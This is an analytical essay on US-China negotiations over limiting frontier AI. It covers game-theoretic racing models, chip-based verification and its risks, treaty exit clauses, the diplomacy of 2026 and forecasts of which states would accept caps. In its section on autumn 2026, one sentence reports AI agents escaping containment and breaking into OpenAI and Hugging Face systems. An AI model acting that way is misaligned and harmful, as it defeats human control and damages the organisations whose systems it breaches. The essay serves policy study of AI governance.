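*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It also argues that agreements to share power afterwards are feasible only if people work on them before that acceleration starts. One reason is the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing what position one will hold under them. A government has a reason to want protection for losers while it might be one of them, but not once it knows it has won.

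In Aarne and Petrie's model, when the two powers are equally likely to win, each expects a payoff of 0.675 from racing, so both would sign an equal agreement. As one pulls ahead, it expects more from racing, and it will no longer sign once its chance of winning passes 74%. An equal agreement therefore stops being possible before the race is over, and nobody can measure the chance of winning well enough to know when.

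The United States and China already know a good deal about their positions. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States has far better access to chips. A lead of some months does not settle who would win, but officials may believe it does. If each government put its own chance of winning at 75%, each would value the race at just over 1 and refuse to sign, although they could not both be right. Overconfidence on both sides can prevent an agreement just as a real lead can.

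An early bargain also has to hold later, when a state with a decisive advantage could ignore its promise to share power and nobody could force it to comply. The bargain would be safer if it determined who held the chips and models before the race was decided. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes something of this kind, spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. That would protect American allies from the United States but would offer China nothing.

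### Inspections that could help an attacker

Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both would save money. Coe and Vaynman explain this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot agree. Coe and Vaynman find this problem among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had good reason to worry, because American intelligence used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of them.

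An attacker could also use the chip register in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to choose targets. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that Ukrainian drones considerably damaged Russia's AI programme by hitting three data centres of the technology company Yandex. Iran's nuclear sites were attacked even though they were under international safeguards, so a Chinese general could reasonably doubt that inspections protect a site.

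China would have a further reason to avoid a register. According to Mahmood, China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, and most of what it uses comes from American chips that it has smuggled in or rents remotely. A list of serial numbers would help American officials trace how the smuggled chips arrived and close the routes. The United States would worry more about its models. An inspector who copied the weights of an unreleased model could end the American lead at once.

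Aarne and Petrie's proposal partly addresses this problem. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant "guarantee processor", which could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed a rule without revealing the rest of its work. The powers would first have to trust the processor, and a rival's engineers might have hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Each bloc might also build the protective casing for the other's chips. They advise against letting a bloc supply the only processor in its rival's chips, because that bloc might be able to switch the chips off.

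The chips could enforce an agreement either by only reporting what they compute or by blocking forbidden work. With reporting alone, the other side would notice cheating quickly and could respond, so the cheat's chance of winning would stay near one half. But both countries would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, and a collapse of the agreement could start a very fast race. With blocking, neither side could cheat until someone found a way to bypass the restriction. Whoever did would have a large advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted, and Aarne and Petrie think this may make states less willing to sign.

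Inspectors could look for doctored chips by examining a random sample, such as one in every thousand. Aarne and Petrie calculate that they would then have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. By the same method, they would almost certainly detect a batch of 12,800, but would have only a 12% chance of detecting a batch of 128. As training gets cheaper and smaller batches become useful, inspectors need to examine a larger sample to give the same assurance, while the amount a country can safely show them stays about the same.

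### A way out

A government that fears being trapped in an agreement can ask for a time limit and a right to leave. Finke recommends that an agreement between China and the NATO countries last five years, while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or let it end.

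The agreement's length is well chosen, perhaps because a fixed ceiling will have little effect after five years if efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year. Finke does not give this reason, but warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse will spend its last years preparing to race.

Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The clause is meant for a case where an outsider that was well behind obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to resume by the time the outsider was ready. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

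This clause would reassure the leader in AI more than the follower. A country with a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks, so the notice period protects the other members only if inspectors stay and the ceiling applies until it ends. Even then, the follower would know the leader could regain its advantage after four months. A longer notice period would ease that worry but leave both powers exposed to an outsider.

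Great powers have often insisted on exits and have used them. The table is based mainly on Finke's survey of treaties.

| Treaty | Length | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
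| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States left, returned and gave notice again |

None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would end. To write such conditions into an AI agreement, negotiators would have to agree on what makes AI safe enough, which researchers have not managed to do. A fixed term is easier to write, and it suits governments that distrust each other because neither has to rely on the other's judgement about when the danger has passed.

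The record would worry China somewhat more than the United States, because the United States withdrew from both the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Still, the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, and Washington and Moscow went without large missile defences for most of that time.

### What companies and governments did in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower development of frontier AI and made new commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The paper gives three causes for the call: AI agents had escaped containment and broken into the systems of OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, there was evidence that people had tried to use Claude for bioweapons research, and public anxiety had grown.

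In the model's terms, they were telling governments to use a higher value of *d*, and they know the technology better than most officials do. They may also have had a financial motive, because frontier companies were losing a great deal of money and a slowdown that applied to everyone would let them spend less without falling behind.

President Trump rejected international control of AI before the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as totally rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI. He added that he would not stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked the leading countries that day to share information about new safety risks. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's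 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just dismissed.

Trump's first objection, to globalist schemes, leaves some room for an agreement like the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would give the United States a veto. His second objection would rule out any cap, whoever ran it.

The US administration chose a voluntary arrangement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI, calls for companies to have internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits. Mahmood notes that nothing in it legally compels the signatories to act. It also does not limit how much computation they may use. It could still help a later treaty, because a government with auditors inside its companies would know much more about what it was promising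 to restrain.

### Waiting for a longer lead

Mahmood also reports that American policymakers want to extend the country's lead over China, which some estimates put at six to twelve months, by up to two years before negotiating. They would do this by closing loopholes in the export controls. China might then prefer an early deal to a more lopsided one later. This is a newspaper columnist's account of officials' thinking, not a published policy, but the administration's actions fit it. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

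Aarne and Petrie's model supports part of the reasoning. If a longer lead raised the American chance of winning from 80% to 95%, the value of the race would rise from 1.08 to 1.28 for the United States and fall from 0.27 to 0.07 for China. The United States could demand more, and China would have less reason to refuse. But the United States would also be less interested in any agreement, and a government that had worked so hard to get ahead might struggle to stop.

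Waiting also makes an agreement harder to verify. Two years of sixfold annual gains would cut the cluster needed to train a 10²⁶-operation model in three months from 12,800 H100s to about 360. An agreement that inspectors could police in 2026 might depend largely on trust two years later.

Mahmood doubts that a leading country would ever give up its advantage, arguing that past strategic arms treaties were made between equals or after one side had decided it could not win. The Washington Naval Treaty is at least a partial exception. The United States had the industry to outbuild every other navy, but it scrapped most of the battleships it had under construction and accepted equality with Britain. Japan accepted a limit three-fifths as high. The sacrifice was easier for the United States because Congress had been reluctant to pay for the ships. American AI companies face no comparable constraint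 while investors keep funding them.

### The two summits with Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned follow-up as the first dialogue on AI between the two governments under Trump.

Both governments published lists of what they agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which the two countries establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, matches it closely. However, the White House said the leaders had agreed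 to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list still called it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced less in writing. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure it always stays under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*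 (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but does not say what they are.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention such an agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

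| Date | Position or commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | The United States rejects international control of AI | Trump's speech at the UN |
| 26 September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Written lists from both governments |
| 29 September | Safety controls and audits at American AI companies | A signed accord without legal force |
| 19 November | AI should always stay under human control | Xi's remarks, in China's written account |
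| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports |
| 20 November | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview |

The United States and China have jointly committed in writing only to talk and to report incidents. These commitments fall in the weakest of the three categories of limit, and they do not even include testing new models. The military understanding would go further, but it concerns how armies use AI, not how capable the systems may become. It is also easy to promise, because neither government can see inside the other's command centres.

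China's statements are harder to interpret than America's. Xi has repeatedly asked for coordination and human control, and Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief considers AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. These concerns could be sincere, but a follower with no fear of AI would also ask for limits, because limits would hold back the leader, and in the model the follower gains far more from signing than the leader does. Accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be much better evidence of sincerity, since a government that only wanted to slow its rival would be reluctant to let them in.

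The American position is clearer. In the same interview, Bessent called the country's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said he thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. A government that believes this thinks it is likely to win, and Trump's remarks about the industrial revolution imply a high value for *U*. That puts the United States in the lower left of the first table, where it would accept limits only if it had a very large fear of catastrophe. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

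## Which states the evidence predicts would join, hedge or refuse

The nuclear record gives some idea of which states would join if the United States and China overcame their reluctance, agreed on a limit and asked everyone else to accept it. The statements that governments signed in 2026 provide a partial check. This forecast would be easy to reinterpret later to fit events, so this section needs to show each step of the reasoning.

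### Five predictors

| Predictor | Direction in the nuclear record | What to look at in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a leading power | Dependent states joined sooner when asked and stopped weapons work when threatened | Where a country gets its chips and cloud services, and who defends it |
| Security threat | Threatened states joined late, hedged or refused, unless an ally protected them | Active enemies, and AI already in military use |
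| Trade openness | Open economies mostly avoided the bomb | Exporters that need AI, and exposure to sanctions |
| Own capability | Capable states joined later | Clusters of 13,000 H100s or more, and companies training large general-purpose models |
| Value of access | It mattered to states that already ran reactors, and little to others | Chip orders waiting for a licence, and public services that run on foreign closed models |

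Trade openness is the hardest of the five predictors to apply to AI. Open economies had little use for a nuclear bomb, but their exporters want AI, so openness could make a government either more or less likely to join. The scores below therefore leave it out. For each of the other four predictors, +1 means that a state's position makes it more likely to join, −1 means that it makes the state less likely to join, and 0 means that the effects are mixed.

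| State | Dependence | Threat | Capability | Access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Brazil | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| Israel | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| India | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Russia | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The scores are rough judgements, and nothing in the nuclear record justifies weighting the predictors equally. Two totals look wrong. Israel scores higher than France, although it has stayed outside the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties and France has joined all three. An acute threat should therefore count for more than one point. Brazil ties with Norway, although Brazil took 30 years to join the NPT. Its main objection was that the treaty was unequal, which none of the five predictors captures. The forecasts below include manual corrections for both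 problems.

### Where the computing power is

Most governments have very little that a cap would restrict. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. The same year, Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. These shares are approximate because Epoch AI's list covered at most about a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reason to hide what they have.

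Developers are even more concentrated in a few countries. American companies train the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company is close to the frontier. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but an American company owns it.

About 160 countries would give up almost nothing under any kind of limit. Kenya and Sierra Leone, for example, have no planned training runs that a cap would stop. Such governments would probably sign almost any agreement that gave them access to AI and cost little to administer, though many would be slow to ratify it.

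### Norway

Norway represents the American allies that have no frontier AI developer. It had a research reactor by 1951, earlier than almost any other country, but still ratified the NPT in February 1969, seven months after the treaty opened for signature. Russia is a neighbour and a threat, but NATO protects Norway, and a cap on advanced AI would not force Norway to cancel any model of its own.

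Supervision would burden Norway more than a cap would, because its cheap hydroelectric power attracts foreign data centres. Plans announced in 2025 for a site near Narvik called for 100,000 Nvidia chips. Norway has no frontier developer, but it may therefore have to admit inspectors to a frontier-sized cluster that mostly serves foreign customers. It would probably agree, since it gains little from keeping those customers' secrets.

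Norway's dependence may also decline. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it leads Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and that the region's ministers adopted a statement on overreliance on a few providers. In November Norway agreed to work more closely with Britain on compute, defence and AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These steps would spread Norway's risk, though it would still depend on American chips.

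### The United Arab Emirates

Among the Gulf investors, the United Arab Emirates would very likely accept testing and probably inspectors too. It has already dropped Chinese suppliers and accepted American security rules to get chips, and it gave up uranium enrichment in 2009.

The Emirates are less certain to accept a cap, because they are spending heavily to become an AI power and not only a customer. If the reported 500,000 chips a year arrived, one year's supply could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days. But four-fifths of those chips were to go to American companies, so the United States would keep much of the control. The Emirates would probably hedge within the rules by signing a cap that the United States insisted on and keeping their clusters, engineers and smaller models ready in case it lapsed.

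### India and Brazil

India has refused to join the NPT since 1968, arguing that it divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. But it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rules for everyone, and let inspectors watch it destroy its stockpile. This suggests that India would want an AI agreement to apply the same rules to every state, and that it might accept inspections under one that did.

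The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bind India, the United States and China to the same ceiling, which should make it more acceptable to India. But it gives the United States and China a veto each, so inspections would be partly under the control of China, a rival with which India fought a deadly border clash in 2020. India also wants its own large models and has the engineers to build them. It would almost certainly refuse to join on these terms. A permanent seat on the council might persuade it to join, but China would have to agree to that.

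Brazil faces no comparable enemy, so its objections are easier to meet. It joined the NPT in 1998 but has never accepted the Additional Protocol. In 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing all of its centrifuges at Resende, saying that full access would reveal industrial secrets. It has been more willing to admit inspectors from Argentina, and since 1991 the two countries have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency. An AI agreement with regional inspectors could probably win Brazil's support sooner than one with American and Chinese inspectors.

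### France

France is the clearest case of a middle power with its own AI developer. French governments have often accepted the substance of a rule before agreeing to be bound by it. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member of the NPT, but it did not join until 1992.

France's response to a cap would depend mostly on how high it was set. Mistral has already trained models above 10²⁴ operations, so the draft treaty's limit would end its main line of work. A cap of 10²⁷ would stop the leading American developers while leaving Mistral room to catch up, and a French government could present that as a success. France might therefore lead the campaign for a high cap but refuse a low one. It would also expect a seat on any council overseeing the cap, as it has on the UN Security Council.

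### Israel

Israel has active enemies and uses AI in war, so it would see both a cap and a register of its data centres as dangerous. Its dependence on the United States gives it a reason to accept limits, but in 1969 that dependence led only to a private understanding about Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

As with earlier arms treaties, Israel would most likely stay outside or sign without ratifying, while promising the United States not to train models above the ceiling. It would mostly keep that promise, because no Israeli company leads in such models. The United States could then use its veto on the council to block action against Israel. Other governments would notice the exemption, as they noticed the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India.

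### Russia

Russia helped write the NPT and joined at once, but that treaty recognised its arsenal. It also helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it. The AI draft gives Russia no special status and would require continuous monitoring, which the Biological Weapons Convention never did. Ukrainian drones have hit Yandex data centres, so a list of Russian data centres would be especially sensitive.

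Chip suppliers have little left to threaten Russia with, since sanctions already deny it most Western chips. China, Russia's largest trading partner by far, could still press it, but has been reluctant to do so over Ukraine. Russia would gain from a cap that held back the United States, so it might well sign an agreement without inspectors, but it would very probably refuse one that included them.

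### The forecast

The next table gives the chance that each state would ratify within three years, assuming the United States and China had agreed on terms like the draft's and were both pressing others to join. The cap in the fourth column includes the inspections needed to verify compliance.

| State | Testing and incident reporting | Supervision of compute | Cap or halt | Likely conduct under a cap |
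|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 95% | 90% | 85% | Joins and complies |
| United Arab Emirates | 95% | 75% | 65% | Joins and hedges |
| Brazil | 85% | 50% | 45% | Joins late and restricts inspectors |
| France | 95% | 55% | 40% | Bargains over the ceiling, then hedges |
| India | 80% | 30% | 20% | Refuses and builds its own models |
| Israel | 75% | 20% | 15% | Stays out but makes private promises |
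| Russia | 65% | 15% | 10% | Refuses inspectors |

These estimates are judgements informed by the record, not results from a statistical model. Confidence is high that nearly every state would accept testing and that Norway would accept more than Israel or Russia. Confidence is low for the middle of the cap column, where a change in the ceiling or in the council's seats could move Brazil, France or India by 20 points or more. Adding up the estimates in each column gives about six of the seven states accepting testing, but only about three accepting supervision or a cap.

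If China stayed out and kept selling without conditions, the estimated chances of the Emirates, Brazil and India accepting a cap would fall sharply. If neither leading power took part, a binding cap would make little sense even to Norway, because it would restrain almost nobody able to reach the limit.

### The call of September 2026

Governments have not been offered a cap, so what they signed in 2026 tests only the column for testing and reporting. The best test is the statement that the leaders of Norway and Finland published on 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

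- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

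Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre had explained his thinking a few days earlier, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about the pace of AI development. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. His concern is close to the fear of losing control of AI, which has no counterpart in nuclear weapons, and his government has no AI developer to protect.

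At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders included Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

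France was missing from the list, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out, but it joined on 23 September. Two days later the list had 26 countries, but the United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland were still absent, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, had also found Japan and India missing on 22 September. Britain's absence is odd because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

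The scores fit the signings fairly well. Norway and the Emirates signed at once. India, Israel and Russia did not, and France hesitated for two days. Brazil scored as high as Norway but was not among the first 20 signatories, although its objection to unequal treaties should not have mattered for a text that treats all states alike. The fit deserves only modest credit, because anyone scoring these states in December 2026 already knew who had signed.

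Dependence on the United States fits less well than the signing rates alone would indicate. Of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, 11 (35%) signed at the launch, compared with nine of the 161 UN members outside NATO (under 6%). In Gibbons's theory, close allies join early because they share American preferences and respond to American requests. But the United States had not asked its allies to sign, and the 11 that did arguably acted against an American preference. President Trump dismissed international control of AI the day after the launch, and none of the 11 is known to have suffered for signing.

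A simpler explanation is that Norway and Finland approached friendly governments, so the high NATO share may reflect whom they contacted more than which states wanted limits. Støre was already in close contact with foreign colleagues before the launch, and six of the first 20 countries are Nordic or Baltic. The share could also be high because signing carried little risk. Allies can differ from the United States over a statement, but they might behave quite differently if their chip supply were at stake.

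The Call sets no cap, creates no inspections and is not binding, and its strongest request is to "explore" an institution. Kazakhstan signed it within three months of joining both the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO, and apparently saw no conflict among the three. The two largest non-signatories hosted about nine-tenths of the computing power that any later limit would have to cover, based on Epoch AI's 2025 shares.

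### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a second statement. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is more detailed than the September text. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and say they will publish non-sensitive findings. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training, and governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

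On sharing reports of incidents, the wording is weaker. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but the official list is the better guide. Stanciuc also reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text was too weak, and the declaration contains no shared limits on risk.

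France has behaved much as forecast. It joined someone else's statement late, then wrote its own and included its national developer, Mistral, on the list. In that statement, France asks developers to address the removal of safeguards from models while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development", which suits Mistral. The statement sets no limit on the size of the models Mistral may train.

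Only five of the first 20 countries behind the September Call also signed the more detailed Paris text. The added detail may have put governments off, but the meeting was small, and countries such as Germany or Kenya may not have been asked in time. Japan and Britain signed in Paris after staying off the September Call, so it probably wasn't opposition to testing that kept them away in September.

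### Votes and declarations on military AI

On military AI, the threats a state faces and its capability predict its behaviour better than its dependence does. The UN General Assembly votes regularly on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts support at more than four-fifths of UN members. In December 2025, the United States, Russia and Israel were among the six states that voted against it. All three have capable armies and expect to use such weapons.

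The resolution does not ban anything. Binding rules would have to come from negotiations. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without deciding whether to begin any. Those talks work by consensus, so a few unwilling states can hold up the other 160.

Declarations outside the UN have attracted fewer governments. In February 2025 about 25 signed a French text on human control over weapons that use AI. A year later, 35 of the 85 governments at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed principles for military AI, but the United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024, so a change of administration was enough to reverse its position.

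Ukraine signed at A Coruña in the middle of a war in which it relies heavily on drones and AI. Based on threat alone, we would have expected it to act as Israel did. But Ukraine also depends on European governments that favoured the text, and the principles did not require it to give up any weapon. A threatened state with generous allies can have good reason to sign a declaration even if it would refuse a binding rule.

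### Russia's resolution

A November 2026 vote on civilian AI divided governments along different lines. Russia had proposed a resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

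Norway, Canada and Australia, which had all just asked the UN to explore a new institution, voted against the draft. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks on it had begun. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted in favour, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue on AI.

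The vote is therefore poor evidence about which states would accept limits, because many governments were judging the sponsor and the forum, and none of the predictors includes who proposes a text. It does show what Russia wants. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the resolution as a defence of countries that want a digital future free of dictation by a few states and corporations. The Russian state news site Vesti.ru, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), reports the sponsors' view that AI must not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. The resolution left out military AI, the subject on which Russia had most to hide. A government that argues this way will support wider access to AI and a larger role for the UN, but it is unlikely to accept inspectors under an American veto.

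### What a signature is worth

A government's signature on a statement that imposes no obligations is weak evidence that it would accept a cap. Suppose 40% of governments really would accept one, and that 90% of those sign the statement, as do 70% of the others. A government that signs then has a 46% chance of being willing, up from 40%. If signing instead means admitting inspectors, and 60% of willing governments sign but only 5% of unwilling ones do, the chance rises to 89%.

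Ratification, which turns a signature into a legal obligation, is somewhere in between. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements in an Uppsala University database to find out why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, had the most signatories that had not ratified it. There were 33 in their data, about a quarter of all signatories, though the number is 25 in newer UN records. The share was 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

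They expected badly designed treaties to have larger gaps, but neither the number of verification measures nor the presence of rules for settling disputes made a significant difference. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which fits Kaplow's view that inspections attract states. But a government that dislikes inspections can refuse to sign at all, and the gap then excludes it. For example, the measure includes Israel's unratified signature on the chemical treaty but not its absence from the NPT.

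Drawing on earlier research and individual cases, Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the main reason states sign agreements without ratifying them. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president can also abandon what a predecessor signed, as Trump did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. They argue that signing is an easy way to send a signal to other countries, but that states ratify only once domestic interests accept the agreement. They see the same pattern in AI, where one assessment found that companies had kept, on average, only 53% of their voluntary commitments to the White House.

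If 120 countries signed an AI cap and a quarter of them never ratified it, the remaining 90 could probably manage without 30 countries like Nepal, but the cap would fail if the missing countries included the United States. The draft treaty's two-member council makes this problem worse, because one failed vote in the US Senate would leave China as the only member able to run it.

Inviting foreign inspectors into one of its own large data centres could test Norway's support for limits better than another declaration. Norway could do this as leader of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, without waiting for a treaty. The companies that rent the chips would object, and some might move their work elsewhere. If Norway went ahead anyway, it would be the first time it had made a sacrifice to support limits.
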